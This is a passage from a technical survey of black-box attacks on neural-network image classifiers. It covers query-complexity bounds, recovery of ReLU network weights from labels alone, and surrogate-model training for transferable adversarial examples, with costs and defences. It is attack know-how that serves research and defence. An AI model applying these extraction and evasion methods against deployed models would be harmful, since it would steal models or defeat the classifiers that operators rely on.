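Suppose that all the data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. Split the target's weight vector into a part $w_\parallel$ inside the subspace and a part $w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. For every data point $x$,

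$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_\parallel \cdot x + b,$$

because $w_\perp \cdot x = 0$. The labels therefore give no information about the $d-k$ dimensions of $w_\perp$, however many of them the attacker collects. An attack can still move along $w_\perp$.

Adding a third input with weight 12 to the two-dimensional example gives $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 12x_3 - 12$. If $x_3$ is zero in all the data, a copy that ignores it agrees with the target on every data point. At $(4, 2.5, 0)$, the copy's nearest boundary point is 2 away, but the target's is only $10/13 \approx 0.77$ away, because the full normal $(3, 4, 12)$ has length 13. The cosine between the two normals is 0.38. An attack designed on the copy still fools the target, but it needs a perturbation 2.6 times the size of the smallest one that would work. Queries at freely chosen points would fix the copy, because a single bisection along $x_3$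 reveals the missing weight.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that training produces this situation by itself. A ReLU network replaces each neuron's weighted sum with zero if it is negative. Gradient descent changes the weight vector of each first-layer neuron only by adding multiples of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value. That part still affects the output when an attacker moves an input off the subspace.

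The resulting gradient can be large. If $\ell$ is the number of missing dimensions and $a$ is the share of first-layer neurons active at a data point, the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the subspace almost certainly has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2d}}.$$

MNIST images have 784 pixels, but Melamed and colleagues found that 153 dimensions contain 95% of their variance. For data confined to a subspace of that size, with half the neurons active, the bound is 0.45. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 dimensions contain 95% of the variance.

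A large gradient does not prove that a small change will flip the label. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small change will do so, but only when the missing dimensions greatly outnumber the neurons. With 153 dimensions out of 784, their condition allows a network of at most three neurons. Real images also vary slightly in the remaining directions, so their labels carry some information about those directions. However, the mechanism is more general than the theorem and would help explain why the Fashion-MNIST networks agreed much less often on random pixels than on test images.

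A surrogate trained on the same data starts from different random values, so an attacker can't use its leftover weights, those outside the subspace, to infer the target's. The attacker can learn those only by querying the target. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, made networks more robust in directions outside the subspace.

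### Networks that take exponentially many queries to copy

In the worst case, copying a neural network completely takes an astronomical number of queries, even if the copier can choose any query and see the network's exact scores for each one. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks for which this is true.

The construction starts with three ReLU neurons that all read the same input. Together they can produce a triangular bump, which is positive inside a chosen interval and zero everywhere else. Call the bump for input $i$ $t_i(x_i)$ and scale it to peak at 1. For $k$ inputs, the network computes

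$$\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(t_1(x_1) + \dots + t_k(x_k) - (k-1)\right).$$

Each bump is at most 1, so the output is positive only if all $k$ bumps are positive, which means the input lies inside one small box.

If each of the $k$ inputs can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible boxes. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them, so finding the right box can take $p^k$ queries. A network with 30 such neurons reads ten inputs, so with 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) there are about $10^{24}$ boxes.

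But a copy that always returns zero would disagree with this network on only one input in $10^{24}$. The theorem therefore limits functionally equivalent copies, which must match the target on every input, but doesn't rule out high fidelity on ordinary data. It is also a worst-case result for the class, and trained networks may have structure that lets an attacker recover their weights directly.

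Checking a finished copy can be intractable too. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which no fast general algorithm is known. The proof turns one NP-hard problem, subset-sum, into a comparison of two networks. Subset-sum asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target $T$. The first network always returns zero. The second has one on-off input for each number, adds up the numbers whose inputs are on, and passes the sum through a narrow bump centred on $T$. The two networks differ only if some subset adds up to $T$, so a fast test of equivalence would also solve subset-sum quickly.

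Jagielski and colleagues take a third limit from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das and colleagues, 2019). It applies to statistical-query algorithms, which use training data only through noisy averages. Gradient descent is the best-known example, since it averages the loss gradient over batches of data. For networks with random weights whose neurons output only a sign, the number of samples these algorithms need grows exponentially with the network's depth. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broader class of neurons.

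This suggests that training a copy on the target's answers could fail for deep targets. In experiments, Das and colleagues found that random networks with few layers were learnable and that performance fell sharply as they added layers. However, trained networks are far from random, and their training data give the copy a useful starting point. The bound also does not cover attacks that solve for individual weights instead of averaging over data.

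### Finding one adversarial example without a copy

An attacker looking for one nearby misclassified input does not need to learn most of the boundary. Nelson and colleagues proved how many fewer queries such an attacker can need when one of a classifier's two classes is a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. Learning the boundary of a general convex set takes a number of queries exponential in the dimension.

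Suppose that the original input belongs to the convex class and that the attacker measures changes by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The changes of $\ell_1$ size at most $C$ form a diamond-shaped region with $2d$ corners, each of which changes a single coordinate by $C$. If all the corners keep the original label, so does every point in the region, because the class is convex. If a corner has the other label, it is an adversarial example at distance $C$. The attacker therefore needs at most $2d$ queries to determine whether the smallest adversarial change is larger than $C$, and can then bisect on $C$.

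Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, and the attacker knows that the smallest change lies between 0.01 and 10 and wants to come within 10% of it. Bisecting on a logarithmic scale takes seven rounds, so 14,000 queries are enough. Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least $d$ queries in the worst case, which is 1,000 in this example.

The result depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the region of allowed changes is a round ball, which a shape with only a few corners cannot enclose tightly. For 1,000 input dimensions, the lower bound of Nelson and colleagues is about $10^{62}$ queries to guarantee a change at most twice the size of the smallest possible one. An attacker needs this many because the target's convex class might be a ball with one slice cut off, and ruling out every possible slice requires searching the whole surface.

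HopSkipJump finds small $\ell_2$ changes with a few thousand queries because it offers no such guarantee and real networks are not designed to make their nearest boundary point hard to find. If instead the class the attacker wants to reach is convex, the number of queries grows only as about $d^5$. For 1,000 input dimensions, that is still about $10^{15}$ queries, so an algorithm that theorists call efficient may be useless in practice.

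### Query complexity as half the possible damage

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) measures an attack's success over the whole data distribution. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the true labels and the learning algorithm that produced the target, but not the training sample or any random choices the algorithm made.

From here on, $\varepsilon$ is again the perturbation budget. The attacker sends $q$ queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then commits to a rule $p$ that moves any input $x$ to a point $p(x)$ at most $\varepsilon$ away. The attack succeeds if the target errs on at least half as many inputs as it would under the best attack made with full knowledge of the target. The query complexity is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker succeeds against 99% of the targets the learning algorithm might produce.

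This attacker cannot send further queries after seeing the image to alter. HopSkipJump sends its queries after seeing the image, so lower bounds under this definition do not apply to it. The definition fits an attacker who uses the queries to train a surrogate and then attacks it.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner use a different definition in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their attacker receives a fixed set of inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one. They show that if an attacker can do this with few queries, all fixed in advance, then a small sample is enough to train a robust classifier.

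Głuch and Urbanke derive their lower bounds from a counting argument. An attacker that makes no random choices always sends the same first query, and the earlier answers determine each later query. With yes-or-no answers, $q$ queries can produce at most $2^q$ sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules.

Let $s$ be the largest share of possible targets against which any single rule succeeds. Then $2^q$ rules together succeed against a share of at most $2^q s$. To succeed with probability $1-\kappa$, the attacker needs $2^q s \ge 1-\kappa$, or

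$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

If no rule works against more than a fraction $s = 10^{-6}$ of targets, an attacker who must succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries. This lower bound reaches 1,000 queries only when $s$ is about $2^{-1000}$.

A single fixed rule is an attack that uses no queries, so $s$ also measures how well an attack can transfer. If one fixed rule achieves half the possible damage against 10% of targets, the bound falls to four queries. This method can therefore prove a target safe against attacks that use many queries only if attacks prepared without queries almost never work on it.

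The minimum number of queries falls when each answer carries more information. A label from a 1,000-class model carries at most about 10 bits, so the same argument gives a bound about a tenth as large as for one-bit answers. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025), which studies language models, generalizes the bound to an attacker who wants to identify one of $K$ possible secrets. If the secrets are equally likely, each answer reveals $I$ bits on average, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of $\kappa$, the attacker needs at least $((1-\kappa)\log_2 K - 1)/I$ queries. For a 1,000-bit secret and a failure probability of 1%, that is 989 queries at one bit per answer and 99 at ten bits.

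### Bounds for particular learning algorithms

To apply the counting argument, Głuch and Urbanke had to show, for particular algorithms, that no single rule works against many targets. The table gives their results, with constants dropped.

| Learning algorithm and task | Queries an attacker needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary, two parallel lines of data | A constant number | Argued informally |
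| Nearest neighbour, same data, training set of size $m$ | At least order $m$ | Proved for attacks that do nearly all the possible damage |
| Quadratic network, two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions | At least order $d$ | Proved for a simplified model of the errors |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. In the first task, the two classes occupy parallel line segments in a plane. The classifier makes mistakes near places where one segment has a wide gap between its training examples and the other does not. Because the examples are independent, finding a gap in one place doesn't help the attacker find gaps far away. The attacker therefore has to search the whole length of the segments, which grows with the training set.

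A linear boundary on the same data has no such local detail. Two bisections find two points on it, and these determine the line, so the number of queries the attacker needs does not depend on the number of training examples.

The concentric-spheres task puts one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. The network squares the weighted sums of its inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid. The data look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to stretch the ellipsoid in any direction, and the attacker has to find out which. Describing an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions takes about $d^2$ numbers, so Głuch and Urbanke expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough for an attack.

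Their proof of the lower bound replaces the network's errors with one randomly placed cap on a sphere. They conjecture that the real errors, which are more complicated, are at least as hard to exploit. For the 500-dimensional version of the task, the two estimates are 500 and 250,000 queries.

Both proofs also cover only attackers who must achieve a share $1-\lambda$ of the possible damage, for some unspecified positive $\lambda$, which is more than the definition requires. An attacker who must achieve only half might need fewer queries.

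### Accuracy and added randomness as protection

Głuch and Urbanke also prove a bound that increases with the target's accuracy. Let $\delta$ be the target's error rate on ordinary inputs and $\eta$ its error rate under a full-knowledge attack. The theorem assumes that, for every point within $\varepsilon$ of the data, a target trained on a fresh sample has at most a $C\delta$ chance of misclassifying that point. The attacker then needs at least

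$$\log_2 \frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$$

queries. To see why, take any fixed rule $p$. Each point $p(x)$ has at most a $C\delta$ chance of being in error, so the rule's average error rate over possible targets is at most $C\delta$. It can therefore reach an error rate of $\eta/2$ on at most a share $2C\delta/\eta$ of targets. Putting this share into the counting bound gives the result, with the 3 allowing for the small probabilities of failure.

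The concentric-spheres task is the theorem's best case. A quadratic network trained on a million examples had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, yet input changes of size 0.18 raised it to about one half. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\delta = 10^{-20}$ and $C = 1$, the bound is about 64 queries. At an error rate of 0.01, which is more typical of a good image classifier, the bound is only about 4.

Even that figure depends on the assumption about $C$, which transfer undermines. If an adversarial example made on one network often fools others trained on fresh samples, its chance of being misclassified is far above the ordinary error rate. In the split-MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, the second network misclassified 43% of the larger perturbations made on the first. If that rate is typical of retrained networks, $C\delta$ is at least 0.43 and the bound is below zero for any $\eta$, so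 high accuracy guarantees no protection.

A defender can instead make the boundary less predictable on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that works on top of any classifier for two separated classes. It combines random smoothing, which bases each answer on randomly shifted copies of the input, with a random division of the input space into cells. The error rate at most doubles. If the classes are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the number of queries an attacker needs is at least on the order of

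$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon}.$$

This protects only against tiny changes. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388. With constants dropped, a guarantee of 100 queries requires a budget below $\Delta/38{,}800$, and for a budget of $\Delta/10$ the bound is less than one query. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that a defence that forces an attacker to make exponentially many queries in $d$ would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples, but they present their own defence only as a first example of the approach.

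## Recovering a complete network from its labels

Copying a network completely takes exponentially many queries in the worst case, but the proof uses networks designed to be hard to copy. For ordinary ReLU networks, labels alone can determine the weights, apart from changes that don't affect the network's answers. Cryptographers developed the method for recovering the weights by treating them as a secret key and the network as a cipher they can query at will. In September 2026 they first used it to recover trained deep networks from start to finish. The smallest of these had 64 hidden neurons, and each took more than five billion queries.

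### Why the boundary bends

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum, including a constant, is positive, and off otherwise. The inputs for which the sum is zero form the neuron's activation boundary. The activation boundaries of all the neurons divide the input space into cells. No neuron switches inside a cell, so the scores are linear there and any part of the decision boundary inside it is flat.

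The decision boundary usually bends where it crosses from one cell into the next. Suppose that a first-layer neuron with weight vector $w$ switches on at the crossing. The gradient of the score difference then changes from $v_{\text{off}}$ to

$$v_{\text{on}} = v_{\text{off}} + \beta w,$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the score difference. Labels give the direction of each gradient, which is the boundary normal, but not its length. The attacker therefore can't subtract one from the other to get $w$. A single bend shows only that $w$ lies in the plane spanned by the two normals. Another bend caused by the same neuron gives a different plane, and $w$ lies where the two planes meet.

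For example, suppose a neuron has weights $(1, 2, 2)$. At one bend, the normal turns from the direction $(3, 4, 0)$ to $(2, 3, 1)$, and the two flat pieces meet along a line with direction $(4, -3, 1)$. At another bend, the normal turns from $(2, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 3)$, and the pieces meet along $(-2, -3, 4)$. Both lines lie in the neuron's activation boundary, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to both, which means it must be a multiple of $(1, 2, 2)$.

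This leaves the length and sign of the weight vector unknown, but only the sign matters. Doubling a neuron's weights and constant has no effect if the next layer halves the weight it gives that neuron, whereas $(-1, -2, -2)$ describes a neuron that is on exactly where the real one is off.

### Finding and measuring a bend

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) finds bends by following the decision boundary. The method bisects between two inputs with different labels to reach the boundary, steps sideways, and bisects again to find another point on the same flat piece. The line through the two points stays on the boundary until the boundary bends. The method then locates the boundary again beyond the bend and measures the normal on each side.

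The averages that HopSkipJump uses are far too noisy for this purpose. Instead, the attacker steps slightly off the boundary along one axis, then bisects along each of the other axes to find the distance back to the boundary. These distances give the ratios between the normal's coordinates, much as axis-by-axis bisection recovers a linear classifier. With $d$ inputs, each normal takes $d-1$ bisections.

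The attacker must also work out which bends come from the same neuron. When there are many inputs, two unrelated planes almost never have a direction in common, so a shared direction suggests that the same neuron caused both bends. Carlini and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair among a million bends would take weeks of computing. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test that makes the extraction several orders of magnitude faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

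### Working through the layers

A deeper neuron's activation boundary is bent in the input space, because earlier neurons switch on and off along it, but it is flat in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Once attackers have recovered the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input, map the remaining bends into that space, and recover the second layer in the same way. They then repeat this for each later layer.

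While a neuron is off, it outputs zero, which hides the weight the next layer gives it. The attacker therefore needs bends where different earlier neurons are on. Carlini and colleagues found that a few thousand bends were enough for early layers, while later layers could need millions.

The attacker also needs every sign in a layer before moving to the next, which made the earliest label-only attack impractical. Chen, Dong and colleagues presented that attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Asiacrypt 2024). For a two-class network with $n$ hidden neurons in $k$ layers, they estimate that the attack takes on the order of $n \times 2^{n^2+n+k}$ steps, and the number of queries grows as $2^n$. With 64 hidden neurons in four layers, that is about $2^{4170}$ steps. Carlini and colleagues report that the deep networks recovered this way had at most four hidden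 neurons.

Carlini and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the network's size. From each bend, they walk along the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the side where the tested neuron is active, its changing output makes later neurons change faster, so the next bend tends to come sooner. The speeds on the two sides differ by a factor of only about 1.2 on average, so they take a majority vote over 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

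*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) recovers the signs from measurements the attacker already has. The on-side normal contains a multiple of $w$ that the off-side normal lacks, so the on-side normal's cosine with $w$ varies more from bend to bend. The method, which corrects for distortion by earlier layers, was tested on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 bends per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five, while walking along the boundary from the same bends found 337.

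### Neurons that almost never switch

Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. They recovered the weights to about 18 bits of precision and found every sign. However, they took shortcuts that a real attacker could not take. They computed boundary normals from the network's own weights, and at each layer they assumed they had recovered the earlier layers perfectly. The experiment therefore showed that the individual steps work, but it was not a complete attack from labels.

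The polynomial-time claim also depends on the assumption that every neuron causes bends often enough to find. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this on 20-layer networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In each layer they identified the neuron least likely to switch, and its chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. Finding a bend caused by such a neuron can take exponentially many queries.

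The copy can omit neurons that are always off, because they never affect the output. But omitting a neuron that is always on distorts the weights recovered for the next layer, and collecting more bends reduces this error only up to a point.

In the 2025 paper's remedy, the attacker leaves out the ReLU of an always-on neuron, which only passes on a weighted sum. The next layer also forms weighted sums, so the attacker can recover the combined effect from bends in that layer. This makes the attack feasible again, but the copy is guaranteed to match the target only on inputs that keep the neuron on.

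### The first complete extraction of trained deep networks

An updated version of the Carlini paper included a complete attack from labels, but on a network with specially chosen weights that made the signs easier to find. The 2026 attack by Ito and colleagues was the first to recover trained deep networks using only queries. These networks had 784 inputs, ten classes, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

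In the deeper layers of trained networks, few combinations of neurons were active together, so bends caused by a later neuron could be mistaken for evidence of a neuron in the layer being recovered. The attack filters out these false candidates by calculating where each candidate's activation boundary should cross the decision boundary and checking for a bend there. If a weight is still unknown, the attack searches for more informative bends or recovers the weight from the next layer.

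| Training data | Hidden layers | Bends collected | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | $2^{32.3}$ (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | $2^{36.6}$ (106 billion) | 93 of 96 | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | $2^{32.3}$ (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | $2^{36.6}$ (106 billion) | 95 of 96 | 99.7% |

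The missing neurons were on for at most 1% of random inputs. After scaling each weight vector to length 1, the largest error in any recovered hidden neuron was less than 0.00001. This small error is stronger evidence than the agreement rates, which Ito and colleagues measured on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise rather than on images. A neuron that is almost always off for noise might be on for many real images, so the copies of the six-layer networks could do worse on real images.

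### What the queries cost

The four-layer networks have 13,546 parameters and took about 390,000 queries per parameter to recover. The six-layer networks have 14,090 parameters and took about 7.5 million queries per parameter. Adding two small layers raised the total number of queries twentyfold because the researchers collected 20 times as many bends.

Collecting bends took almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. For the four-layer MNIST network, the remaining steps took only about 840,000 queries and a few minutes of computing. Google's image service once had a limit of 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the attack on this network would take 5.6 years, and the attack on its six-layer counterpart would take 112 years. At the Amazon prices listed by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the queries would cost about $530,000 for the four-layer network and $10.6 million for the six-layer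 one.

An attack that runs in polynomial time can still need a very large number of queries. The number of bisections per normal grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If the number of queries per bend grows at the same rate, a single bend would take about 51 million queries for a 224-by-224 colour image, enough for more than 10,000 RayS attacks of 5,000 queries each. Even on MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 1,000 queries could not measure one normal to the required precision.

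Better methods could greatly reduce the number of queries. Storing 13,546 numbers to the precision achieved takes roughly 230,000 bits, and a ten-class label carries at most 3.3 bits, so the counting argument from the previous section gives a minimum of about 70,000 queries. The attack used about 77,000 times as many. Ito and colleagues list more efficient collection of bends as an important goal for future work. An attacker who can accept an approximate copy can instead train one on the target's answers.

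### Assumptions that deployed systems break

The 2026 attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any list of real numbers. It also assumes that the target computes with high precision and consists only of fully connected layers with ReLU neurons.

Unrestricted inputs may be the hardest of these to obtain. The attack used about 170 queries for each coordinate of each normal, many of them to locate the boundary very precisely. 8-bit image files are already too coarse for HopSkipJump's usual settings, and they limit bisection along one coordinate to eight queries. The attack also starts from Gaussian inputs, which include negative values that these files can't store.

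Carlini and colleagues also used 64-bit arithmetic, while deployed networks often run at 32 bits or fewer. Rounding shifts the apparent position of the boundary, and the errors build up as the attacker works through the layers. The attacker can calculate at higher precision but cannot control the precision of the target network.

Companies rarely publish the architecture of a private model, but attackers may be able to infer it. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows how to infer it for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image and many neurons share the same weights. The recovered weight vectors are zero outside the patch, which reveals its size, and their repeated values show which neurons share weights. Liu and colleagues identified the architecture of every network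 they tested, whether the target returned labels or scores, with few extra queries.

Their work also shows that not every layer has to be fully connected. Other activation functions are a greater obstacle. Many transformers use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their decision boundaries curve gradually and have no sharp bends to find.

### What scores add

With raw scores, an attacker can detect a neuron switching anywhere in the input space, not only where its activation boundary meets the decision boundary. Along a straight line through the input space, a score rises or falls at a constant rate within each cell, and the rate changes where a neuron switches. Let $S$ be one of the scores, and suppose that the attacker has found a point $x$ where a first-layer neuron switches. For a small enough step $\delta$,

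$$S(x+\delta) + S(x-\delta) - 2S(x) = c\,|w \cdot \delta|,$$

where $c$ is the same for every $\delta$. The linear part of the score cancels, leaving only the neuron's contribution. A step along each axis gives the size of each weight relative to the others, and steps along pairs of axes show which weights have the same sign. For 784 inputs, about 3,100 queries determine the whole weight vector up to a common factor. Two bends found from labels cost about 530,000.

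Scores also make it easier to tell on which side of its activation boundary a neuron is active, because the output usually changes faster on that side. Researchers had a polynomial-time attack using scores by 2023, a year before the one using labels. Neurons that never switch on or off remain a problem, since no query reaches their activation boundaries.

But the score attacks need almost exact scores, because the quantity on the left of the formula is tiny for small steps and rounding to a few decimal places can erase it. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that earlier papers on extraction from scores had recommended returning only labels as a defence. The later attacks show that extraction is still possible when scores are hidden, though it takes far more work.

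## Training a surrogate model on the target's answers

An attacker who can accept an approximate copy can train a surrogate model instead of solving for the target's individual weights. The attacker sends the target some inputs, records its answers, and trains the surrogate on these pairs as ordinary labelled data. This takes thousands of queries instead of billions, but the surrogate may disagree with the target on inputs the attacker has not queried.

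### The substitute-model attack

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used this method in the first practical attack on a neural network hosted by an online service. The attacker starts with a small set of seed inputs that resemble the target's usual ones, such as ten images of each handwritten digit. The attacker also picks an architecture suited to the task, such as a convolutional network for images. The target labels the seeds, and the attacker trains the surrogate on the labeled seeds.

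A hundred images are too few to train a good classifier, so the attacker makes new inputs from the old ones. Let $y$ be the label that the target gave to $x$, and let $F_y(x)$ be the surrogate's probability for that label. Each input yields another one, a step of size $\lambda$ away:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right).$$

The target labels the new inputs, the attacker retrains the surrogate from scratch on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Each round doubles the set, so $\rho$ rounds starting from $n$ seeds take $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries, or 6,400 for 100 seeds and six rounds.

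A positive step raises the probability of the label the target gave, so it tends to lead away from the boundary. Papernot and colleagues found that the surrogate matched the target better when they reversed the step's direction every few rounds. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixel values outside the valid range, so clipping cancels the steps.

Their first target was a digit classifier that the service MetaMind had trained on MNIST images they uploaded. MetaMind returned only labels and kept the architecture secret. When they started from 150 other MNIST images, the surrogate reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.0%. They then altered 10,000 test images with FGSM on the surrogate, using $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and MetaMind misclassified 84.2% of them. When they started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate reached only 67.0% accuracy,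 but MetaMind still misclassified 78.7% of the altered images. These rates count every altered image, whether or not it fooled the surrogate, and include the roughly 5% that MetaMind misclassified even without the alteration.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) also used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, as the surrogate. To save queries, they doubled the surrogate's training set in each of the first three rounds and then added only 400 new inputs per round. The table gives the share of altered images that digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified, again with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The 2,000-query attacks used both the slower growth and the reversed steps.

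| Queries | Amazon, network surrogate | Amazon, linear surrogate | Google, network surrogate | Google, linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which explains why a linear surrogate did so well after 800 queries. All three services had trained on digits that the researchers supplied, and a change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see. The results therefore show that the method works without inside knowledge, but provide little evidence about harder tasks or smaller query budgets.

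Defensive distillation did not stop the attack, because the surrogate has useful gradients even if the target does not. Adversarial training was effective. When Papernot and colleagues trained their own target on adversarial examples with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, attacks of that size from a surrogate succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

### Choosing the queries

Random inputs make poor queries for training a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, and their surrogates failed to learn from it. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier strategy by Tramèr and colleagues, which uses a quarter of its queries on uniformly random inputs and the rest on points between them near the surrogate's boundary. After 102,400 queries against an MNIST network, this surrogate matched the target on random inputs better than any rival did. Its agreement score on real digits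 was only 6.3%, so the boundaries between noise patterns evidently reveal little about the boundaries between digits. The score averages over classes, so it can fall below the 10% that guessing would give.

Synthetic inputs work better when they start from natural ones. Juuti and colleagues noticed that steps towards the nearest other class soon produce overlapping points, which add no new information, so they moved each input towards a randomly chosen class in several small steps. On MNIST, with 100 seeds and 102,400 total queries, targeted attacks from their best surrogate succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the original substitute-model attack.

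Most of that gain came from training the surrogate better rather than from the queries. Tuning the learning rate and training time and using dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) raised the targeted success rate from 10.6% to 28.3%, with queries still chosen the old way. Choosing target classes at random added about four points, and taking larger steps added roughly seven more.

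Natural images may matter more than any rule for generating new ones. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) altered targets so that unusual inputs got answers from a second model, whose boundaries were unrelated to the task. The accuracy of the copies then depended on how much data similar to the target's the attacker had. Without such data, the attacker had to make far more queries. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker who has such data mostly uses the target to label it. However, they measured accuracy on the task, and a query that doesn't improve accuracy may still improve the surrogate's gradients.

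### What scores add

Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on natural images alone, using either labels or full probabilities from the target. Using probabilities instead of labels raised the surrogate's agreement with the target on test images by at most three percentage points, but it helped the attacks much more. With 500 MNIST queries, the success rate rose from 48% to 65% for untargeted attacks and from 16% to 20% for targeted ones. With 2,150 queries to a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, targeted attacks succeeded 25% of the time with labels and 35% with probabilities.

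A likely reason is that the scores at two nearby inputs constrain the surrogate's slope between them, and an attack depends on that slope.

### Fidelity with a small budget

A surrogate can also learn from images that the attacker never queries. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and trains on the guesses as well. The targets were classifiers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives fidelity on test images.

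| Queries | CIFAR-10, queried images only | CIFAR-10, MixMatch | SVHN, queried images only | SVHN, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.6% | 88.8% | 79.5% | 96.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.0% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 97.5% |
| 4,000 | 87.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 97.6% |

On both tasks, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a more faithful copy than 4,000 queries without it. However, the unlabelled images came from the target's own training set, which few attackers would have.

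Image generators can supply the surrogate's training images. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, and trained a surrogate on 200,000 of the images before sending any queries. The surrogate was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 93.9% for the target. Labels from 5,000 queries raised its accuracy only to 81.5%, and labels from 200,000 queries raised it to 87.9%. When the target returned scores instead of labels, 5,000 queries were enough to reach 88.8%. Earlier methods that started with no images reached 10–13% after 5,000 queries, about the same as guessing.

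Shi and colleagues also report that 150,000 queries gave transfer rates of 71% with labels and 99% with scores, for untargeted attacks with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Those rates need replication because, with scores, the method's success rate on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is exactly 1.00 percentage point above its CIFAR-10 rate for each of the six attacks. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same difference every time.

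*SoK* (2026), a review of extraction and privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, advises researchers to plot fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting only a final figure. It does not rank methods across papers, because studies often change the starting data, the architecture and the detail of the answers together. This problem affects the gap between MixMatch and the diffusion method, since MixMatch started with the target's training images and the diffusion method started with none.

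### Does a more faithful copy give better attacks?

Many researchers assume that a surrogate is more useful for later adversarial attacks if it has high fidelity, meaning that its answers closely match the target's. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes high fidelity as highly valuable for such attacks, and Jagielski and colleagues give the same reason for pursuing it.

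The 2016 experiments partly support this assumption. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and its transfer rate, because a traffic-sign surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as two with 71%. But across the nine surrogate architectures they tested on MNIST, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88, or 0.81 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture. Architectures without convolutional layers had the lowest accuracy and the lowest transfer rates.

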